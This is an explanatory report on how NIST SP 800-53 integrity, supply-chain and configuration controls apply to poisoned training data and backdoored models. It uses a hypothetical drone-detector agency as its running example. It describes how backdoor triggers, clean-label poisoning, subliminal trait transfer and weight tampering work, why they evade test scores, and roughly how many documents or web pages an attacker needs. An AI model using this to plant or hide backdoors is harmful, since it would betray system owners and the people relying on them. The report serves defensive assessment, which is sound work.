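# Applying NIST SP 800-53 integrity, supply-chain and configuration controls to poisoned training data and untrusted AI models

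## What are these controls, and what would they have to show about an AI model?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems and the organizations that run them. Each numbered safeguard is called a security control. Some controls are technical, such as a check for altered files, and some are mostly paperwork, such as a plan for managing suppliers. A federal agency picks a set of controls for each system, has someone check that they work, and then asks a senior official to sign an authorization to operate.

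The catalogue dates from 2005 and was designed for conventional technology, meaning programs that people wrote and the machines they bought to run them. Agencies now put AI models through the same process. A model's behavior comes from training on data rather than from code written line by line, so an attacker can plant unwanted behavior by corrupting the data, the answers attached to the data or the finished model. Security researchers call this poisoning. An official who signs for such a system needs to know what the controls establish about the model itself, as opposed to the server it runs on.

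NIST writes the catalogue under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the base text of the current fifth revision, states that NIST's standards do not bind national security systems unless the officials with authority over those systems expressly approve. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies still helped to write the fifth revision. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, also publishes its own starting selections from the catalogue, so military and civilian assessors work from the same numbered list.

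### How a system gets its authorization

A system gets a signature by going through NIST's Risk Management Framework. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide to securing AI systems from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, lists the framework's seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

To prepare, the organization assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it can tolerate. The system's owner then rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do as low, moderate or high. That rating determines a starting set of controls, which the owner trims or extends to suit the system. Engineers put the controls in place, and the owner describes them in a system security plan. An assessor checks whether they work, and the authorizing official uses the findings to decide whether the system may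 operate. The organization monitors the system for as long as it runs, and a big enough change can require a new decision.

By signing, the official accepts the system's residual risk, which Kressel and colleagues define as whatever remains after the security measures are in place. An organization can also transfer this risk or handle it by other means, such as a contingency plan. A signature means that someone with the necessary rank has looked at the residual risk and taken responsibility for it, not that anyone has found the system free of danger. This only works if the official has a fair idea of what the risk is.

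Assessors work from a companion volume, SP 800-53A, which has them read documents, interview people and test mechanisms. For one enhancement of CM-3, the control on approving changes, the web reference *CM* lists documents including change requests, approvals, audit records and the security plan; interviewees including administrators, developers and members of the change control board; and tests of the change process and the automation behind it. An assessor can do all of this properly and learn a great deal about how the organization handles changes to a model without finding out anything about what the model has learned. Kressel and colleagues also point out that AI systems often behave non-deterministically, and they worry that assessors who built their criteria on conventional systems may miss the threats specific to AI.

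### Enhancements, baselines and overlays

The catalogue has 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use. Each family has a two-letter code. SI-7, for example, is a control in the System and Information Integrity family, and SI-7(1) is a control enhancement, an optional strengthening of SI-7. NIST (2025) issued the current version, release 5.2.0, in August 2025 to improve the security of software updates and patches, and did not change the baselines.

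Much of the controls' wording consists of blanks for the organization to fill in. SI-7, for instance, covers whatever software, firmware and information the organization lists. An agency could list "model weights and training datasets" or only "operating system files", and either would fit the wording. Whether a control covers a model therefore often depends on what the organization chose in its security plan, so that choice is the first thing worth looking up.

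A baseline is the set of controls that NIST prescribes for a system of low, moderate or high impact. myctrl.tools' *CM Configuration Management* shows that the sets grow with impact. CM-2, which requires an agreed description of the system's configuration, is in all three baselines. CM-3 is added at moderate impact, and CM-3(1), which automates the approval of changes, is only for high-impact systems.

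An overlay adjusts the controls for one kind of system or use. It can add controls to a baseline, set values that a control leaves open, or explain how a control applies to an unfamiliar technology. NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI and plans to finish it in 2027, if it has the resources. In a draft outline for "predictive" AI, which classifies or forecasts, NIST (2026) assumed that the organization already has the moderate baseline in place and divided a model's life into training, deployment and maintenance. The outline proposes including SI-7, CM-3 and SR-4, the control on provenance. MITRE has already published a table matching AI threats to controls.

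That project now has a different name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and that it uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so even a simple image classifier counts as Super Intelligence. Giella found agencies still using both "AI" and "SI", sometimes on the same page. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that legal definitions are unchanged for now. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlay project was renamed on October 20, while documents issued earlier kept their wording. "SI controls" could now mean either the integrity family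 or any safeguard for AI. Here, "SI" refers only to the control family.

### What the SI, SR and CM families are for

The System and Information Integrity family, with 102 entries, aims to keep a running system in good order through patching, malicious-code scans, intrusion monitoring, spam filters and input validation. SI-7 bears most directly on stored files. Its current wording, reproduced in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, requires an organization to employ "integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" to the items it has listed, and to act when the tools find one. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7*, mentions parity checks and cryptographic hashes as suitable tools. Its examples of software are operating systems, middleware and applications, and its examples of information are personal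 data and security metadata. Model weights are not among these examples, though "information" is broad enough to include them.

Supply Chain Risk Management is a newer and smaller family, with 27 entries. Before the fifth revision, a single control, SA-12, dealt with supply-chain threats in FedRAMP's baseline, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Survey of FedRAMP's New Supply Chain Requirements*. Now there are controls for reviewing suppliers, getting notice when one is compromised, and detecting tampering and counterfeits. SR-4 requires an organization to "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of the systems, components and associated data it has listed, according to FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)*. NIST defines provenance as "the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes", according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's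 *NIST 800-53 SR-04*. A training dataset fits easily under "associated data". Other parts of the family focus more on physical goods. For example, FedRAMP's guidance on SR-3, the general control on supply-chain processes, is about the custody of devices. FedRAMP includes SR-3 in every baseline but SR-4 in none, so a cloud provider can meet even the highest baseline without keeping the provenance record that SR-4 describes.

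Configuration Management, with 56 entries, is meant to keep track of what a system consists of and prevent anyone from changing it unnoticed. It includes an inventory of components, limits on who may make changes, and a record of approved settings. Under the current text of CM-3, in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, the organization decides which kinds of change need approval, reviews each proposal, approves or rejects it "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses", and keeps the records. The enhancement CM-3(2) adds testing before a change becomes final. CM-4(1), which FedRAMP includes only in its most demanding baseline, adds analysis in a separate test environment, where the analyst looks for flaws, incompatibility or "intentional malice". This is about the closest the three families have to a check for something planted deliberately, but the control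 doesn't specify how an analyst would find malice in a file of weights.

### Where a model comes from

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it does. A detector, for example, is a model that finds objects in images. Its training data are images, and their labels give the correct answers, with a box around each object and a name for what is inside. During training, a program runs the model on an image, compares its guess with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this a huge number of times. If enough trucks are labeled as sheds, the model learns to identify trucks as sheds.

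Few organizations train a model from scratch. They take pretrained weights, which another party has already trained on a large general collection, and continue training on a smaller set of their own, a step called fine-tuning. This costs less because the model can already pick out edges, textures and shapes and only has to learn the new task. However, the owner also inherits whatever else the earlier training put into the model. Kressel and colleagues write that the cost of training large language models pushes most organizations toward outside models, open or proprietary, with "little or no method of determining the risks". They call models "essentially opaque" and say that vendors do not characterize their training data well. Image models are smaller, but their owners are in much the same position.

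Suppose a federal agency flies drones over a stretch of coast and wants software to mark the vehicles and boats in the footage. It rates the system as moderate impact. Its engineers download pretrained weights for an object detector from a public repository. A contractor's workers draw labeled boxes around the vehicles and boats in several thousand frames of the agency's footage. The engineers fine-tune the detector on those frames, and the authorizing official authorizes the system to operate. Every quarter, as the seasons change and new kinds of boat appear, the contractor labels more footage and the engineers retrain the detector.

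Outsiders have shaped nearly everything that determines this detector's behavior. The weights come from a publisher the agency doesn't know, which trained them on pictures the agency has never seen. The labels come from a company whose staff the agency did not hire. The footage is the agency's own, but anyone who drives a truck along the beach can affect what it shows. The set of files changes four times a year.

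### Three claims about one file

Someone at the agency holds up the detector's weights and says they are fine. That could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the file is unchanged since a stated reference point, such as the day the engineers downloaded it or the day the official signed. This is a claim about integrity, which SI-7 covers. It could mean that the file came from the source named in the paperwork, which is a claim about provenance, covered by SR-4. Or it could mean that the model behaves as intended, marking the trucks and boats it should, even when a truck has a particular pattern painted on its roof. A model that fails only when such a pattern is present has a backdoor, and the pattern is the trigger.

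None of these claims implies another. If the publisher planted a backdoor before uploading the weights, the agency can hold an exact copy from the true source, with both facts documented, and the detector will still miss the painted truck. An engineer who retrains the detector without approval breaks the integrity claim but may produce a better detector. CM-3 instead governs legitimate changes such as each quarter's retraining, which replaces the old reference point. The agency uses CM-3 to approve the new one and document that decision.

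With ordinary software, people treat the claims as one, usually without harm. A vendor's engineers can read and test the source code, and a later check that the delivered program is genuine and unaltered ties it back to that review. Reviewers miss flaws, some of them deliberate, but they have readable code to examine. The publisher of the drone detector's weights could show the agency the training code and every number in the file, and a reader still would not learn from them what the model does when the painted truck drives by.

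## How does poisoning work, and how much access does an attacker need?

When a training program compares a model's guess with a label, it computes a loss, a number that is large when the two are far apart and close to zero when they agree. Its adjustments to the weights, written θ, aim to make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

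Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $f_{\theta}(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. The formula has no term for what is true or what the owner wants. Learning any pattern that helps predict the labels will lower the loss, even if an attacker planted that pattern.

Suppose someone slips m extra images into the drone detector's training set, showing trucks with a painted pattern on the roof and no box drawn around them. The program now minimizes

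$$\frac{1}{n+m}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} L \;+ \sum_{\text{planted}} L\Big]$$

The detector can reduce the planted sum by learning to ignore any truck with the pattern. This doesn't raise the clean sum, because the pattern never appears in the clean examples. If the attacker had left the boxes off ordinary trucks, lowering one sum would tend to raise the other, since similar trucks would have a box in one and none in the other. The clean examples, being the majority, would then mostly determine what the detector learned. A rare trigger avoids that conflict, which is a large part of why a backdoor can work with few examples.

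Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all mislabeled as 7, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network answered 7 only 9.8% of the time. The shapes of the digits 0 to 4 were enough to predict the wrong label, so the network learned little about the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%, because only the patch now distinguished the mislabeled images of those digits from the correctly labeled ones.

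Adding good data therefore made the backdoor stronger. This means that diluting poisoned data may not work, and that a trial model trained only on a suspicious batch may understate the risk.

### NIST's classes of poisoning

In AI 100-2 E2025, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) describes availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning.

Availability poisoning degrades the whole model until it is unusable. Researchers made an early spam filter block legitimate mail by training it on "spam" full of words from legitimate mail. Flipping labels at random is a simple method, but it may require changing a large percentage of the data. The damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so a routine acceptance test is a decent defense. NIST also describes a less obvious case, in which the operators of an industrial plant retrain their attack detector on data from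 daily operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, and the retrained detector will treat a later attack as normal. The drone agency also retrains on data from daily operation, using whatever its cameras recorded last quarter.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a small number of inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as one particular boat. A broader version targets a whole subpopulation, such as every white pickup. There is no trigger to find, and the model still works on other inputs. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof that no general defense against the subpopulation version is possible.

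In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training data. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels. A trigger can also be a physical object that is unlikely to attract attention, such as the sunglasses and earrings that later researchers used against face recognition. Later researchers also used natural-looking reflections as triggers against image classifiers.

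NIST says that targeted and backdoor poisoning cause "integrity violations". The term here means wrong outputs on the affected inputs, whereas SI-7 is about altered files.

In model poisoning, unlike the other classes, the attacker changes the model itself rather than its data. It can serve any of the goals above.

### Poison with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls some of the examples but not their labels, and every label is right. The agency therefore couldn't detect it by hiring a second contractor to check the first one's boxes.

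NIST's example is malware classification. Anyone can submit a file to a public threat-intelligence service, but antivirus engines label it, so the submitter controls only the file's contents. With images, an attacker can make small changes that a person doesn't notice but that affect what the model learns. A labeler who marks an altered picture of a truck as "truck" has still labeled it correctly.

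The drone agency could face a cruder version of this attack. Suppose an attacker paints the same pattern on many shed roofs along the coast. The contractor correctly draws no boxes around the sheds, and the detector may learn to associate the pattern with having nothing to mark. If the attacker later paints the pattern on a truck, the detector may miss the truck. The attacker needs no access to the agency's network, files or contractor.

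The attack might well fail. The detector can learn to recognize a shed from the rest of the picture, so training may ignore the added pattern. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that change labels. It still considers the clean-label attacker more realistic, because far more people can contribute data than can edit labels.

### Why the test score does not move

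Before the agency accepts a detector, its engineers run it on frames they kept out of training. Say these frames contain 4,000 vehicles and a clean detector finds 3,760 of them, or 94%. A backdoored detector will find about the same number, because none of the 4,000 has the pattern on its roof. Even if three painted trucks were in the frames and the detector missed all three, the score would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small a drop for any engineer to investigate.

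The poisoning can be harder to detect if the test frames come from the same batch as the poisoned training frames. A planted image in the test set also has no box around its truck, so when the detector misses the truck, the scoring program counts the miss as correct.

Language models can also carry a backdoor without scoring lower on general benchmarks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained without poisoned data.

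### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

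The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random places. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

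Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. If the attack works, the model writes normally until the phrase appears and then produces random text. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text gets less predictable. An increase of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

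The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the older assumption.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
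| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model requires almost 22 times as much poisoned data as the smallest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker needs no more of them for the largest model and has more web pages and other sources through which to insert them. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the data. This percentage is a calculation, not a tested result, since the study stopped at 260 billion tokens.

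If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to bring the count below that number. A filter that catches 90% of them cuts 250 to 25, well below the 100 that failed. But an attacker who expects such a filter can write 2,500 so that about 250 get through.

Fine-tuning is closer to what the drone agency does, and here Souly and colleagues got similar results. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% after poisoning 90 (2%) of 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A single labeler could produce 90 bad frames among several thousand. However, both studies tested language models,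 and neither measured how many frames a pretrained image detector would need.

### What the study left open

The 250-document study tested simple backdoors, such as making a model produce gibberish, which an attacker would have little reason to plant in a government system. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The study also did not show that the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product, and they mostly disappeared in a small simulation of that training.

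Hu and colleagues addressed both points in October 2026. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, turned them into command-line agents with a full course of clean training, and tested for the harmful command after every stage. The following results are for the finished agents. In single runs at three model sizes, 250 poisoned documents had no effect. In one run of the largest model, 2,500 made the agent issue the command on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries per prompt. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, which by their figures is around half a million documents, the rate was 92.7% for the more effective of two triggers, an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request.

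The behavior was more complicated and the figures come from models that had gone through much more training, so this isn't a failed replication. It is still a reason not to quote "250 documents" as the number a backdoor generally needs. With the weaker trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% in one of 4 billion, so the count alone did not determine the outcome. Those were also single runs, and the researchers warn that such results are noisy.

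### Getting the documents in

Anthropic also argues that attackers' main obstacle has always been getting chosen text into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They looked at about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages and ran these through a published data-cleaning process. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters. Multiplying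 the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for worse odds. That is a lot of pages to comment on by hand, but a program could do it automatically. The estimate may understate the number of pages needed, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and so did not face spam defenses. An attacker could instead buy expired domains that a published dataset still links to.

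An attacker who gets poisoned text into the training corpus may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favored one company over a rival. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that increase remained.

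The agency's engineers are exposed to this risk even if they never collect web data themselves, because the publisher of their pretrained weights may have done so. But an outsider seems much less likely to get an example into the training set than someone at the publisher or the labeling contractor, who can be certain of doing so.

### A trait that passes through unrelated data

A reviewer who reads all the data might still find nothing wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the procedure. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes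 shows a fondness for cats, and not only when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also found it in a smaller open model.

A teacher can pass a trait to a student only if both start from the same underlying model. This condition is easy to meet with public weights, since anyone can download the same file.

Clarke and colleagues turned the effect into a backdoor. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only valid lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned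 Michael and on none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists did not produce the backdoor, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4%.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Clarke and colleagues also used LoRA for their language models, so their German-speaking student can't show whether the effect depends on it, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The digit reader that Clarke and colleagues trained did not use LoRA, but its poison was plainly visible in the labels. None of these experiments passed a hidden trait to an image detector. The result matters most to an organization that trains on text or labels generated by another model,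 because a careful reading of that material might not reveal a hidden trait.

### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't need to poison any training data. They can change the weights so that the network reacts to a chosen pattern but otherwise works normally.

Finding the right changes to a model is hard, but an attacker can do it by training. NIST describes a method called TrojNN, which works backward from a finished network to find a suitable trigger, then retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger. The attacker needs a copy of the model but not its original training set. The attacker must then get someone to use the altered copy, either by replacing the file on the owner's server or by publishing the copy under an attractive name.

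Most research on this kind of attack concerns federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send model updates to a central server that combines them. A dishonest participant can send updates that contain a backdoor. According to NIST, most such backdoors fade once the dishonest participants stop contributing, but they last longer in the parameters the model uses least.

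An attacker with access to the training environment can also use subtler methods, such as altering the network's structure instead of its weights or manipulating the random numbers used in training. Manipulating the random numbers can make the finished model worse at chosen categories even if all its data are clean. An owner who outsources training gives the contractor this kind of access. NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

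At the drone agency, the tools that SI-7 requires can detect a change to the weights only if it happens after the engineers record their reference copy.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

NIST lists only a few real cases of poisoning. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family.

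There is little reason to doubt that these public cases happened, but they are a poor guide to backdoors. Tay's users corrupted it openly. NIST describes attempts against Gmail but does not say how well they worked. None of the three cases involved a hidden trigger, poisoned pretrained weights or a corrupt labeling vendor. In all three, the owner kept updating the model on material from outsiders, so the attackers could start after its release. The agency's quarterly retraining does the same thing more slowly, which leaves more time for someone to look at the data first.

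*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* makes the stronger claim that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, and states that research from 2025 found several organizations had been victims. The agencies that co-sealed this supply-chain guidance include the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand. The guidance does not name an attacker, a victim or a model. The agencies may know of cases they can't publish, and their word deserves some weight, but an outsider can't check it or tell which kind of poisoning they mean. The guidance is more specific about malicious code inside model files on sharing platforms, which is a different problem from poisoned behavior.

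NIST attributes the short list to the fact that poisoning requires control over the training process, which makes it difficult in the real world. The experiments since 2025 weaken that argument for attackers who can place a few hundred examples in the training data, at least where the planted behavior is simple. The list would also be short if successful attacks were common but dormant, since a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no incident to report.

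## Which controls have been matched to poisoning and provenance threats, and where are the gaps?

No control in SP 800-53 is named for poisoning, so an agency has to work out which existing controls would help. MITRE, NIST and the Department of Defense (DoD) have each published a list that matches some controls to attacks. All three lists include provenance, integrity checks and change control. They differ on which control addresses which attack, and some of the pairings don't work for a case like the drone detector.

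Kressel and colleagues started from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each row of their table covers one threat and lists separately the controls that protect the environment (servers and networks), the AI platform (software), the models and the data. Another column describes the remaining risk. They count 100 controls that AI potentially affects, 25 of them in the SI, SR and CM families.

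DoD's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* groups controls by life-cycle stage instead, with separate lists for designing, developing, using and monitoring an AI system. It marks whether each control applies to the model or to the "infrastructure layer" that hosts it. The guide is advisory, and each part of the department may adapt it. The Department of War, as the department now calls itself, still listed the guide on its website in July 2026. But the guide predates the risk-management process that the Department of War (2025) announced in *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, so some of the procedures it cites may have changed.

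NIST's overlay for predictive AI exists only as an outline from January 2026. NIST's method is to match the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls, identify which of those controls are already in the moderate baseline, and adapt the result to particular uses. It has drafted text for 11 controls and enhancements and named 48 more as candidates. The candidates include SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11 (the control on counterfeit components).

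### Poisoned data

For data poisoning, Kressel and colleagues name six controls: SC-7, SC-8, AC-14, CM-7, SI-4 and SI-10. The drone agency can test them against one of its more worrying cases, in which a worker at the labeling contractor leaves the bounding boxes off 90 frames of trucks with a painted roof.

Of these six controls, only SI-4 (monitoring) and SI-10 (input validation) give anyone much reason to look at what the frames show. SC-7 covers the network boundary, but the frames arrive through a channel that the agency set up for them. SC-8 protects data in transit, but the labels are already bad when they are sent. AC-14 limits what people can do without logging in, so it doesn't apply to this worker, who has logged in. CM-7 turns off functions the system doesn't need, but the agency needs the labels.

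Kressel and colleagues also supply interview questions for assessors, with sample answers. Under SI-4, the assessor asks how the system ensures that data was not "pre-poisoned prior to acquisition". The sample answer is that the system detects this, with a blank left for the methods. Under SI-10, the assessor asks how the agency knows that nobody has tampered with the training data, and the answer should include hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) and other ways to detect changes. The hashes of the contractor's frames would still match, because nobody changed the frames after the worker mislabeled them.

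The models column for SI-4 includes one more concrete check. People build a test set with known correct answers, compare the model's output with it, trace any deviation to its source and report poisoning to the security office. This should catch an attack that degrades the whole detector, but it will miss the painted truck unless the test set includes painted trucks. Kressel and colleagues concede a similar limitation in the residual-risk column, where they say that the "ground truth" used for validation may be incomplete or unlike what the system meets in operation, in which case the checks that depend on it fail.

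In DoD's more detailed description of the attack, an attacker can add data, alter existing data or labels, or interfere with the learning process, either from inside the training environment or through the supply chain. DoD's remedies mostly address attacks from inside: configuration control, identification of users, cryptography, and monitoring to make sure the model trains on "the correct data", which for the drone agency would be the contractor's frames.

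The DoD list for the development stage has about 200 entries, which cover poisoning, unauthorized access, misconfiguration and theft of training data as one group. Of these, 34 are SA-8 and its enhancements, which are general engineering principles such as "reduced complexity". The list includes SI-4 but not SI-10. A team with time to implement only 20 entries gets little help choosing those that address poisoning.

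Among NIST's 11 drafts, only SI-4(2), on automated real-time analysis, mentions poisoning by name. The draft calls for automated methods to identify attempts to subvert the model but doesn't specify which methods. The candidate SI-10(5) looks more promising. It restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which would at least require the agency to write down whose data it trusts.

None of this deals well with an attacker who changes the scene instead of the file. Kressel and colleagues do have a row for physical breaches, which covers attackers who visit the data collection site or alter the physical surroundings, such as by painting the shed roofs. The only control in that row is SR-9 (Tamper Resistance and Detection), which MITRE marks as high baseline only. But in this case nobody has tampered with the drone or its camera.

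According to the residual-risk entry for that row, sensors in the field are harder to protect than servers, but the remaining risk is the same for AI and non-AI systems. That equal rating seems wrong for any system that retrains on what its sensors record. A conventional camera that films a misleading scene produces one misleading recording, but the detector may learn from that recording and repeat the error on every later flight.

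### Model poisoning and backdoors

For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues list only SR-3, which covers supply-chain processes in general. In describing the threat, they recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continuously, and keeping baselines for both the data and the model's performance, but none of these measures appear in the control cells.

This looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice, because the row for lost or corrupted models contains several of the missing controls. They include AC-3, which enforces access rights, AC-6, which keeps those rights to a minimum, and CM-5, which restricts who can make changes. An agency that read only the model-poisoning row would miss all of them.

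SI-7 appears in the row for "backdoor and malware insertion", along with SI-3, on malicious code, and SI-4, but not in either poisoning row. The backdoor row combines planted behavior with ordinary malware, although a tool that finds one may be useless against the other. SI-7 helps only against backdoors added after the engineers record their reference copy.

One of the interview questions for SI-7 is how the agency uses adversarial training, meaning training on deliberately misleading inputs, to test the model. The question is reasonable, but SI-7 is about unauthorized changes to stored items, and a good answer about adversarial training doesn't show that anyone checks for those changes. An assessor who follows the questions literally could credit the wrong control.

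DoD gives SI-7 a larger role. The development list applies it to models as well as infrastructure, and adds enhancements for scheduled integrity checks, automatic responses to violations and code authentication. Oddly, it assigns SI-7(6), the enhancement for cryptographic protection, only to infrastructure. Model weights are stored as files, so a cryptographic hash is the obvious way to detect changes to them.

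The lists are also hard to compare because they define "model poisoning" differently. NIST's taxonomy limits the term to changes to the model itself. Kressel and colleagues include changes to code, training objectives, parameters and training data. DoD includes injected data, altered labels and corrupted learning logic. So the drone contractor's bad labels count as data poisoning for NIST and as model poisoning for DoD, and they could fall under either of MITRE's two rows. An agency that copies controls from one list to another should compare the threat descriptions, since the same heading can cover different threats.

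Kressel and colleagues write that the possible routes for poisoning are so numerous, and so incompletely known, that attacks may go undetected "even with vigilant monitoring and testing". In their row on insiders, they say the controls make misuse harder to commit and easier to spot but can't eliminate it. For the agency, insiders include the engineers who retrain the detector and, in practice, the contractor's workers.

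### Provenance and suppliers

MITRE's table covers suppliers much more fully. For external models, Kressel and colleagues list most of the SR family: policy (SR-1), planning (SR-2), general processes (SR-3), provenance (SR-4), purchasing methods (SR-5), supplier reviews (SR-6) and agreements to give notice of a compromise (SR-8). For external training data, they list SR-1, SR-4, SR-5 and AT-3 (security training for particular roles).

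SR-4 is the control that most directly covers where the drone detector's weights and footage came from, but an agency could easily overlook it. It is optional in both MITRE's summary of the 100 controls and FedRAMP's baselines. MITRE's summary also marks SR-4 for platforms and models but not for data, even though the threat table lists it in the data column. The interview questions don't apply SR-4 to data either, and a question about dataset provenance appears under SR-1 instead.

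Kressel and colleagues also reprint an overlay for "high value assets" from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It includes SR-4(2) and SR-4(3), so an agency whose system is a high value asset may already have part of the control.

DoD is clearer here. Its design-stage list for the model itself includes SR-3, SR-4, SR-6 and SR-9, along with SR-4(3), which requires the organization to confirm that an item is genuine and has not been altered. An engineer could apply SR-4(3) to model weights by checking them against the publisher's hash or signature. NIST has not yet written any text for SR-4 or SR-11, and doesn't mention SR-3 even as a candidate. SR-3 may be missing because the moderate baseline already contains it, but the baseline also contains CM-2 and CM-4, and NIST has drafted text for both.

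DoD and MITRE also differ on how much these controls achieve. DoD writes that most of the threats in acquiring an AI system "can be mitigated by ensuring trust and integrity in the supply chain", though it adds that systems need testing under realistic conditions. Kressel and colleagues at MITRE point out that careful sourcing doesn't help if a trusted source has been compromised without knowing it. They also warn that the data supply chain may be too large for the controls to catch every threat.

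MITRE's view is more convincing for pretrained weights. An honest and correctly identified publisher can still ship a backdoor, because outsiders can plant documents in the web data used for training.

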